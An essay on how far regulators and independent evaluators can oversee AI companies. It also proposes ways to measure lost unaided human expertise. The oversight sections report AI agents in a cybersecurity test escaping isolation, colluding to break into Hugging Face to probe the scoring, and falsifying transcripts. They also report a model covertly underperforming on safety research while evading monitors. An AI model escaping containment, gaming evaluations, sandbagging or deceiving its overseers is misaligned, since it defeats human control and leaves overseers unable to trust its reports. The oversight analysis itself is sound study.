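Companies in Britain, the United States and the European Union can release a new AI model without approval from any public body, whereas an airliner must be certified before it goes into service. Outsiders who want to check a model usually depend on the company's cooperation.

In late 2026, no overseer of AI companies had everything it needed to do its job. An overseer needs the legal power to demand information or stop a release, and access to the models and to records of what the models have done. Its staff need enough expertise to understand those records and enough time before a release to act on what they find. It also needs to be free to publish bad news without losing its funding or the company's goodwill.

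| Overseer | Can it compel a company? | When it sees a model | Whose goodwill it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | No | Before release, if the company agrees | The companies' |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | No | Before release, if the company agrees | The companies' and the White House's |
| AI Office (EU) | Yes, since August 2026 | No guaranteed look before release | The European Commission's |
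| METR (non-profit) | No | When a company invites it | The companies' and its donors' |

### Britain and the United States

Britain probably has the strongest government body for testing AI. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its parent ministry, DSIT, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers.

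Those agreements are voluntary. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that they do not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee wants Parliament to fill ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt a deployment.

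In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. Its testers work by invitation, which gives them a reason not to alarm the companies they test. But if the institute became a regulator, engineers who now discuss problems openly with the testers might send lawyers instead.

The American centre is much smaller. It belongs to the Commerce Department and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST, the standards institute that houses it, gives $11 million and planned to raise this to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million, still less than a fifth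 of what Britain spends.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its test results. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two White House officials to ask about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop.

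By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre money and influence. Both could happen, but outsiders cannot tell whether findings have been softened unless the results are published. The government's voluntary framework for testing models, finalised in August, is also secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

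CAISSI lost its leadership and its public voice within months. A law might slow such losses, and in June a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate the agents' conduct. Two of the investigators came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, another non-profit. They published their findings a month later (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

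About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, working from outside the company, concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

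OpenAI gave the investigators fairly generous access. It had planned for them to spend two days on its premises but invited them back twice, for six days in total. They first worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a broader search that brought the total to about 1,300. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

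To check whether they now had everything, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each one originated. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

There was still a good deal the investigators could not check. They could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they had to request data instead of searching the company's systems themselves. Agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications the investigators found were obvious, but they could not rule out ones that were harder to detect.

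The agreement also put several questions out of bounds:

- how the agents' behaviour arose during training
- whether it was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate
- what happened after 13 July, when agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure

Anyone worried about the next incident would most want these questions answered. The investigation covers one week in detail but includes little about whether such an incident could happen again.

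OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say every removal important to their conclusions is marked by a note in the text. One note marks missing details about the main model's training and use. OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100.

METR took no fee, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free credits in six days to run OpenAI's models for their analysis of a single incident. That amount equals 4% of CAISSI's annual budget. A public body without free credits could not afford many investigations like this one.

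The need to keep companies' goodwill may have influenced the report more than money did. The investigators write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They deserve credit for admitting this, and they stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot know how the report would have read if METR had not needed companies to invite it back.

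A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI's terms and called for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has, with full editorial independence. The board did not need Boeing's permission to find out about the missing bolts. METR itself has made a milder request, that companies log such incidents systematically and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

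### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Investigators who work by invitation rely on employees willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found breaches of its rules on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

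The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that the company's complaint was about the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing something useful for safety, and companies have good reasons for some of these rules, since details of their security could help an attacker. Nobody can judge whether OpenAI applied its rules fairly without seeing the rules and the messages.

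Researchers who think they could be fired for talking to an evaluator will say less the next time, even if these dismissals were justified. A company that wants to avoid this could agree with the evaluator in writing, before an investigation begins, on what its staff may discuss.

Employees can also go to politicians. On 13 October former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told a House of Commons committee that they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees can speak more freely, but they no longer see the company's records, so what they know soon goes out of date. The committee includes weak whistleblower protection among the ten gaps it lists.

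### The EU's new powers

Neither METR nor the British institute can make a company hand over its records. The European Commission has had stronger powers under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A large developer would probably fear losing the European market more than the fine.

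The Commission's AI Office has to use these powers. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but some of them promote European AI research and industry, so the number who can test an advanced model is much smaller. Like the FAA, the office could have the authority it needs without enough people to use it.

OpenAI and Anthropic are likely to be the first test of the Commission's oversight. Both have disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

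Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). The exemption could matter a great deal in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI told METR's investigators that the main model was a research model it did not intend to release. The other agents, about 5%, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on the market, so the Commission may have a stronger case over those agents.

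If the lawyers are right, the EU has strong powers over finished products but weak ones over the laboratories where these incidents began. Checks before release don't cover models that a company keeps for itself either. The British committee lists weak controls on training, containment and internal use as a separate gap.

### When AI does the checking

METR's investigators could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Most ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 36 years of full-time work to read them all.

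So the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. These agents missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously.

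Together they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check. Wijk and colleagues think a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but are not confident they would have caught any.

Other overseers could reduce this risk by using a model from a different company, though OpenAI might object to a rival's model reading its records. They could also slip in transcripts containing known misconduct and count how many the AI finds. Neither precaution makes AI analysis trustworthy, but the planted transcripts would at least give an error rate.

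The companies face the same difficulty every day, because AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, including research on safety. Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is only partly reassuring, because the figure counts an engineer who rewrites half of a change the same as one who types a single instruction and accepts the result. It could also stay at 88% while scrutiny declined, for example if engineers handled twice as many changes in the same working hours and gave each one half the attention.

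Safety research is a particularly awkward task to hand over to AI, because the results may lead people to restrict the AI that does the work. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some safety research, and that the company's monitors had mostly failed to detect it.

### Falling behind or catching up

De Zoete and Burnikell, who run Britain's AI Security Institute, warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called this highly uncertain. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

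*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, reports that in the institute's own tests, the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can reliably complete has doubled every five months since late 2024. That is roughly a fivefold increase each year, while even the large budget increase planned for CAISSI is only about two-and-a-half-fold. The comparison is crude, because checking a model that can do five times as much does not take five times as many people. But longer tasks leave longer records, and the length of the records forced METR's investigators to rely on AI.

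Narayan also mentions that an agent at the AI Security Institute did more than its operators intended. If specialists in dangerous behaviour can lose control of a test, the task is probably harder than one would judge from staff numbers.

On the other hand, outside oversight is too new to have much capacity to lose. Britain's AISI did not exist before 2023, and the EU's powers are only four months old. Three people used AI to reconstruct, in six days, most of what about 1,200 agents had done on a message board over several days, which would have been impossible without AI. AISI has published part of its testing software and agreed to share research with its Australian counterpart, so newer institutes can build on existing work.

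Oversight capacity has grown in Britain and the EU but shrunk in the United States, where the largest Western AI companies are based. Whether overseers can keep up with AI depends partly on how much human effort it takes to verify an AI checker's work. If a few spot checks are enough, 100 experts can oversee a great deal. Spot checks were not enough in the Hugging Face investigation, because both the transcripts and the AI's reports on them were hard to interpret. Better models may be clearer and more reliable checkers, but they may also be better at misleading the people who use them.

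However, AI tools would not have closed the most important gaps in METR's investigation. The investigators did not establish how the agents' behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work, because the agreement excluded these questions. Tools that speed up reading do not give investigators access to records that a company withholds. The pessimists are therefore more convincing about legal power and access, though governments could improve both fairly quickly by passing laws.

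Expertise takes longer to build, and AI tools could eventually weaken it. METR's investigators noticed some of the bad analysis because they knew what good analysis looks like. New investigators who have only supervised AI summaries may never learn to tell the difference, which is another possible case of never-skilling. An oversight body could guard against this by having every new investigator work through a few complete transcripts before seeing the AI's analysis of them.

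## How the slow variables could be tracked

METR's investigators recognised bad AI analysis because they had learned to do the analysis themselves. In most fields nobody counts the people who could recognise bad AI analysis, so nobody would notice if their number fell. The table gives one way to track each of the four slow variables.

| Slow variable | Direct measure | Cheaper proxy | Data source | How often | Known threshold |
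|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided expertise | Scores on ordinary or recorded cases with the AI off | Number of people who did the work unaided in the past year | Medical registries, simulator checks, staff records | Yearly | None |
| Institutional memory | Whether a team can run a rarely used process from the records | Number of people who have run it, and how soon they will retire | Restart drills, staff records | Drill every three years, count yearly | None |
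| Trust | Whether people an institution has harmed still apply and appeal | Survey that returns to the same people | Benefit and complaint records, panel surveys | Yearly | None |
| Independent oversight | Share of deliberately planted faults that the overseer finds and acts on | Technical staff per system or company they oversee | Outside audits, budgets | Yearly | None |

Colonoscopy has a minimum detection rate, but this is a quality standard, and nothing suggests that a clinic just below it would be unable to recover. *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* reports that European societies set the minimum at 25%, while American ones raised theirs to 35% in 2024. If clinics measure the rate with the AI on, the standard can hide a decline, because a doctor whose unaided rate has dropped to 20% might still pass with the AI's help.

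### Why usage figures and self-reports mislead

Counting how many people use AI, and for how much of their work, would be easier, but Krueger (2026) objects in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* that such figures don't distinguish uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. People who have AI write all their code may still decide what to build, and get more of it built. He et al. studied a software firm where AI wrote about 90% of the proposed changes, but that figure doesn't show whether the engineers could maintain the product without AI. Low usage isn't reassuring either, since students may avoid a profession years before AI arrives in it.

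Krueger suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people who use the AI and checks on how well they can predict what it will do. He also suggests sending human overseers cases they should flag, to see whether they are just rubber-stamping the AI's decisions. A commenter on his post said that this mostly catches the kinds of failure people already expect. It also misses institutions that identify a fault correctly but respond slowly, or not at all because they fear liability. Several of Boeing's designees knew about the test pilot's ten-second reaction and didn't tell the FAA, so they might well have passed a test of whether they could spot the problem. An audit with planted faults should therefore also record what the organisation did about each one.

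Krueger's list includes people's own reports of feeling disempowered, but these are weak evidence. *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* explains that doctors are aware only of the polyps they see, so a very poor performer can believe they are extremely good. In the 1990s, researchers had patients examined twice and found that individual doctors had missed between 17% and 48% of adenomas. Software developers can misjudge themselves too. Fortune reported that 16 developers in METR's 2025 trial expected AI to speed up their work, but that the tools of the time slowed them down.

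People may also like conversations that weaken their ability to judge and act for themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude to find those that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that the AI had written.

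Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations on which users left feedback, such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They warn that the kinds of people leaving feedback may have changed over that period. Long-running measurements of any of the four variables could be distorted in the same way.

### Counting who can decide

RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed measuring who holds the power to decide. Its paper *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) starts from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome whatever everyone else wants, and minimal if it would lose this power by losing any one member. The paper proposes tracking how the decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal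 ones are and who belongs to them.

Suppose five people decide by majority vote. Any three of them can win, which gives ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. Now two of the five give up their seats to AI systems. There are still ten minimal coalitions of three members each:

| Members | Number of coalitions |
|---|---|
| Three humans | 1 |
| Two humans and one AI | 6 |
| One human and two AIs | 3 |

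Humans still have 60% of the votes, but only one of the ten coalitions is all human. The AIs can't win without a human. If a third person gives up a seat to an AI, none of the ten coalitions will be all human and one will be all AI.

In this example, people lose seats and AI systems gain them, which are two of the three ways Moon and Boudreaux expect human agency to erode. The third is agenda control, where AI shapes which options reach the people who decide. Five humans might, for instance, choose between two plans that an AI picked from fifty. The humans have all the votes, so all ten coalitions appear to be entirely human. An analyst who knew about the AI's selection would have to add the AI to every coalition, because no plan can pass unless the AI selects it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says agenda control would be "practically invisible", so an analyst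 would probably miss it.

Moon and Boudreaux also define an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This is alarming only if the coalition consists of AI systems or cannot act without them. A jury that must reach a unanimous verdict also has only one minimal coalition, which consists of all the jurors, so having a single coalition doesn't by itself show that people have lost control. Who belongs to the minimal coalitions therefore matters more than how many there are.

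Counting coalitions also ignores how members actually vote, so the list of ten coalitions stays the same even if some members always vote together. If all five members of the committee voted independently and at random, each would be on the winning side about 69% of the time. But two AIs built on the same model might always agree. If they did, and the humans still voted independently and at random, the AIs would win 87.5% of the time, losing only when all three humans opposed them, and each human would win only 62.5% of the time.

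Most decisions that people share with AI don't involve a vote. A loan officer, for example, approves or rejects what the AI recommends. For such cases, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. These are easy to record, but a falling override rate could mean either that the AI makes fewer mistakes or that people have stopped checking. Planting errors in the AI's recommendations would help to tell these apart. If loan officers who used to override 10% of recommendations now override 2%, the AI has probably improved if they still catch nine in ten planted errors, but they have probably stopped checking if they catch only three in ten.

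Moon and Boudreaux's most useful proposal on reversal is that organisations should benchmark their "reversibility capacity", meaning their ability to restore human decision-making if they had to. They say this depends on keeping up human expertise, institutional knowledge and the arrangements through which people deliberate. The coalition metrics can't measure any of these. If the committee's rules let a majority decide who belongs, its three humans could vote to remove the two AIs, but only a test would show whether they could then do the AIs' work.

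Boudreaux says RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. These audits could identify risky designs before anyone adopts them. But workplace skills erode over years, so auditors would also have to repeat the audits in workplaces long after a model's release.

### An unaided test, repeated every year

A hospital could run this kind of test on colonoscopy, mostly with records it already keeps. It would switch the AI off on randomly chosen days throughout the year and compare the adenoma detection rate on those days with the rate before the AI was introduced. Choosing the days at random would make it harder to schedule easy patients or the best doctors for the test. The comparison would show whether the rate had fallen, but proving that AI caused the decline would take a randomised trial.

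The baseline has to predate the AI, because a hospital that starts measuring after five years of use will treat any skill it has already lost as normal. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper, similarly measures disempowerment against what a person could have achieved at the start without AI. Hospitals that already use AI can get such a baseline only if they kept detection rates from before they adopted it.

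The number of examinations needed in each period is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates before and after. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change, at the usual 5% significance level. A fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the drop in the Polish study, would take about 820 examinations per period. A fall half as large, to 25.4%, would take about 3,400. For the 19 Polish doctors, that would mean about 43 unaided examinations each in the first case and 180 in the second.

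The test would not measure individual doctors precisely, because with 200 unaided examinations a year, a doctor's rate is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. The formula also assumes that doctors' rates don't vary for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose each doctor's true rate typically drifts by five points between periods for such reasons. The average of 19 doctors would then drift by about 1.1 points, and no number of patients would give those 19 doctors an 80% chance of showing a three-point fall. The test would need more doctors, which is a good reason to run it nationally. The Czech screening registry reports a national detection rate, which was 32.6% in 2025. A registry like this could track unaided skill if it also recorded whether the AI was on.

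All hospitals would have to calculate the adenoma detection rate the same way every year. *Correlation between adenoma detection rate and other quality indicators* notes that the American definition covers only screening examinations, while the European one also includes diagnostic examinations. Switching definitions could therefore change a hospital's rate without any change in skill. Hospitals could save money by counting polyps instead of adenomas, because they wouldn't need laboratory results. *Factors Associated with Polyp Detection Rate in European Colonoscopy Practice* mentions concerns that this measure can be manipulated, but also cites evidence that this may not happen in practice.

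Doctors find significantly more adenomas when they know someone is monitoring them, according to *Challenges Facing the Detection of Colonic Polyps*. A hospital could use this effect by announcing a formal test in some weeks and relying on routine records in others. If detection without AI fell in routine weeks but not in test weeks, the doctors would still have the skill but would be using it less carefully. If it fell in both, they would probably have lost some of the skill.

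Tests of how well people work without AI should not be optional. In August 2025 METR began a new experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers. METR (2026) reports that significantly more developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and it considers the results unreliable partly for this reason. If the people who depend most on AI skip an unaided test, the results will understate the loss of skill. Employers should at least record refusals, because a rising number would show that people are becoming less willing to work without AI, whether or not they still can.

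Examining patients without AI would leave some adenomas undetected. Across the 44 trials that Spadaccini and colleagues reviewed, AI raised the detection rate by eight percentage points. At that rate, doctors working without AI would miss adenomas they would have found with it in about 66 of 820 patients, or about 270 of 3,400. Most of these adenomas would be tiny, and a hospital could reduce the harm by letting the AI run silently and reveal its marks after the doctor has searched each section of the bowel. This would also show the hospital what the doctor had missed. However, doctors who know that help is coming may search less carefully, so this method might underestimate what they can do alone.

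### How long recovery takes

The yearly test measures how far performance drops when the AI is off, but not how long performance takes to recover. To measure recovery, an organisation could withdraw the AI for two months and record how many weeks it takes for performance to regain half of what it initially lost.

Say that a team in the insurance office settled 100 claims a week before it had AI. In its first planned withdrawal, it settles 60 in the first week and reaches 80 two weeks later. Three years on, it again starts at 60 but takes six weeks to reach 80. The yearly test would show no change because the initial drop is the same, but the team now recovers more slowly, perhaps because fewer colleagues remember the work well enough to help. A lake also recovers more slowly from a shock as it approaches its threshold. Recovery is easier to measure in a planned withdrawal because everyone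 knows when the shock happened and how large it was, whereas ecologists often have to infer the speed of recovery from random fluctuations.

If the team never gets back to 80 during the two months, the office could tell slow recovery from hysteresis only by extending the withdrawal or trying retraining.

Detection rates are too imprecise for measuring recovery time. Suppose unaided detection drops by six points and the hospital wants to know whether half of the drop disappears in four weeks or in eight. The two possibilities differ by only about 1.2 points in week four, and telling them apart would take about 19,000 examinations that week in each of the two withdrawals being compared. Recovery time is therefore more practical to measure in jobs where each person completes many tasks a week that can be scored, such as claims handling or customer support.

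Withdrawing AI also gives teams practice at working without it. Teams that do this every year will probably keep more of their skill than teams that never do, much as airline pilots' recurrent checks double as training. This is good for those teams, but it makes their results a poor guide to everyone else's skill. An organisation that wants to assess its whole workforce should pick different teams at random each time.

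### Early warnings from twenty yearly scores

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that long-running studies or methods similar to time-series forecasting might detect disempowerment before its worst effects occur. The statistics that ecologists use to study lakes are an obvious candidate, but they require more information than yearly test scores provide.

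Suppose a country has 20 yearly scores with an autocorrelation of 0.5. The standard error of that figure, its typical error due to chance, is about

√((1 − 0.5²)/20) ≈ 0.19

A rise to 0.7 would therefore be only about one standard error, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The country would need about 250 yearly scores from before the rise and 250 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

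Testing every week would produce 1,040 scores in 20 years, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because a slow variable hardly changes from one week to the next. A rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.7 between years would be a rise from 0.987 to 0.993 between weeks. Even with perfect weekly scores, that is only about 1.3 standard errors. *Virality detection and control strategies in rumor models* (2025) describes a related problem in models of how rumours spread, where autocorrelation can be high because the quantity is barely changing, even though no transition is near.

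Comparing many places at once could avoid waiting for decades. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) develops signals of this kind for networks, and a health ministry could try them on 200 hospitals. But the paper also notes that the parts of real networks differ and may rest at different levels even far from a transition. For example, a hospital with older patients will find more adenomas every year than one with younger patients, and the ministry would have to adjust for such differences for the comparison to be meaningful.

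The signal may also be in something the ministry doesn't measure, as in the models in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*. For example, experienced doctors' scores could stay steady while the supply of trained newcomers collapsed. For the foreseeable future, a ministry will learn more from the level of unaided scores, the number of trainees and the recovery time than from autocorrelation. Average temperature was similarly the better guide in the honeybee study by Proverbio and colleagues.

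### Fast and slow variables in science

Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, tries to apply the same ideas to science as a whole social institution. The fast variables of science look excellent. Researchers in science, technology and medicine publish about 3.5 million journal articles a year, and the number keeps growing. Sobkowicz asks whether the capacities behind this output are declining, and picks four to track: making discoveries, verifying results, keeping the public's trust and attracting able people.

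When psychologists repeated 97 published findings, only 36 held up. By one much-disputed measure, papers also open up new directions far less often than they did in 1945. Almost every funded research project reports success, but this offers little reassurance, because they do so since the researcher, the university and the funding agency all benefit. When Sobkowicz asked funding agencies how many projects had failed, they said either that none had or that they didn't provide such information.

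For each kind of damage, he estimates how hard it is to repair, how long it takes to show up in data and how good those data are. These are four of his 13 entries:

| Kind of damage | Repair | Delay before it shows | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers gaming evaluations | Fast | Short | Partial |
| Loss of public trust | Slow | Short | Good |
| Loss of skilled people | Slow or impossible | Medium | Partial |
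| Loss of institutional memory | Impossible | Very long | Weak or absent |

The ratings are his own judgement. "Impossible" is too strong for institutional memory as a whole, because the NNSA did learn to make Fogbank again. But he may well be right that the losses hardest to repair are also the hardest to see. If so, an organisation that tracks only what it can measure easily will tend to overlook them, and a restart drill every few years is worth running.

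Seemingly good evidence on trust can also mislead when it is averaged across countries. Sobkowicz cites a survey in which only about 7% of people worldwide disagreed that vaccines are safe, but a third of people in France did. The global average alone would have hidden where health officials most needed to act.

He borrows a formula from engineering to explain how hidden damage can speed up:

effective stress = load / (1 − damage)

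When half of a beam's cross-section has cracked, the remaining half bears twice the stress and cracks faster. Similarly, if half the scientists in a field stopped reviewing papers, the others would have twice as many to review, and some might stop too. Damage never heals in this formula, so Sobkowicz combines it with the ecologists' models, which allow for recovery.

He has not yet written the equations for science itself, and one of his definitions needs correcting. He treats discovery and verification as shares of the same output, which they can't be, because he defines discovery as breakthroughs per researcher and verification as a share of publications. He says the data are too fragmentary to tell whether science is near a threshold. He also says that researchers would still have to build and validate early-warning indicators for science. The same is true of indicators for reliance on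 AI.

### What reading should trigger action

Since nobody knows the thresholds, organisations need another way to decide when to act. They could work backwards from what they would have to do without AI, as a shop does when it reorders stock before the shelf is empty:

trigger = people needed + people leaving each year × years to train a replacement

Suppose the insurance office needs ten people to handle urgent claims by hand, loses three capable assessors a year and takes two years to train new ones. It should start training more people when the number who pass the unaided test falls to 16. If training took ten years, as in the earlier example of senior software engineers, the trigger would be 40. When training is slower, the office has to act earlier, while it still seems to have plenty of experts. The formula also works only if enough of those experts have time to teach.

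For test scores, the trigger has to allow for false alarms. If 100 hospitals each compare their unaided detection rate with their baseline, two or three a year will show a statistically significant fall by chance alone. The first alarm should therefore lead to a second test, not to a ban on AI. Requiring two alarms means missing more real falls. With 820 examinations in each test and independent errors, a real fall of six points would set off both alarms only about 64% of the time. The errors won't be fully independent, because a baseline that was too high by chance would exaggerate the fall in both tests. Measuring the baseline over several years would reduce this problem.

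### Gaming, ownership and cost

Once careers or contracts depend on a test, people will prepare for it. An office might rehearse for an announced withdrawal of AI, or assign its three remaining experts to the unaided week. Staff might quietly use AI, as many of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies did. Sobkowicz cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Choosing the people, dates and cases at random makes most of these tricks harder. Using the results mainly to decide on training, with penalties only for falsifying them, would give people less reason to cheat.

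Organisations shouldn't be the only judges of their own tests, just as funding agencies shouldn't be the only judges of their projects. Medical registries and aviation regulators could collect the data on expertise in their fields, and national statistics offices already survey trust. Overseers need someone else to test them, as the Transportation Department's inspector general did with the FAA. Most offices have no such body, but insurers or large customers might demand the test because they would lose money if a supplier couldn't work during a long AI failure.

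AI companies hold data that nobody else can collect. Sharma and McCain analyzed 1.5 million conversations at Anthropic, and outside researchers would need the company's cooperation to repeat the analysis. Even that data set covers only single conversations and doesn't show what users can do without AI.

The output lost by testing staff for a week without AI is moderate and easy to estimate. Call-centre staff solved 15% more problems an hour with AI, so a week without it would reduce a year's output by about 0.25%. If AI doubled people's output, the same week would reduce it by about 1%. Testing a randomly chosen tenth of the staff each year would cut that 1% to 0.1%, though someone would also have to spend time scoring the work. In safety-critical jobs, mistakes during the test could also do harm, so recorded cases or simulators are the better choice. The loss of output will grow as AI improves,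 so employers will be most tempted to drop the test when their staff have had the least practice without AI.
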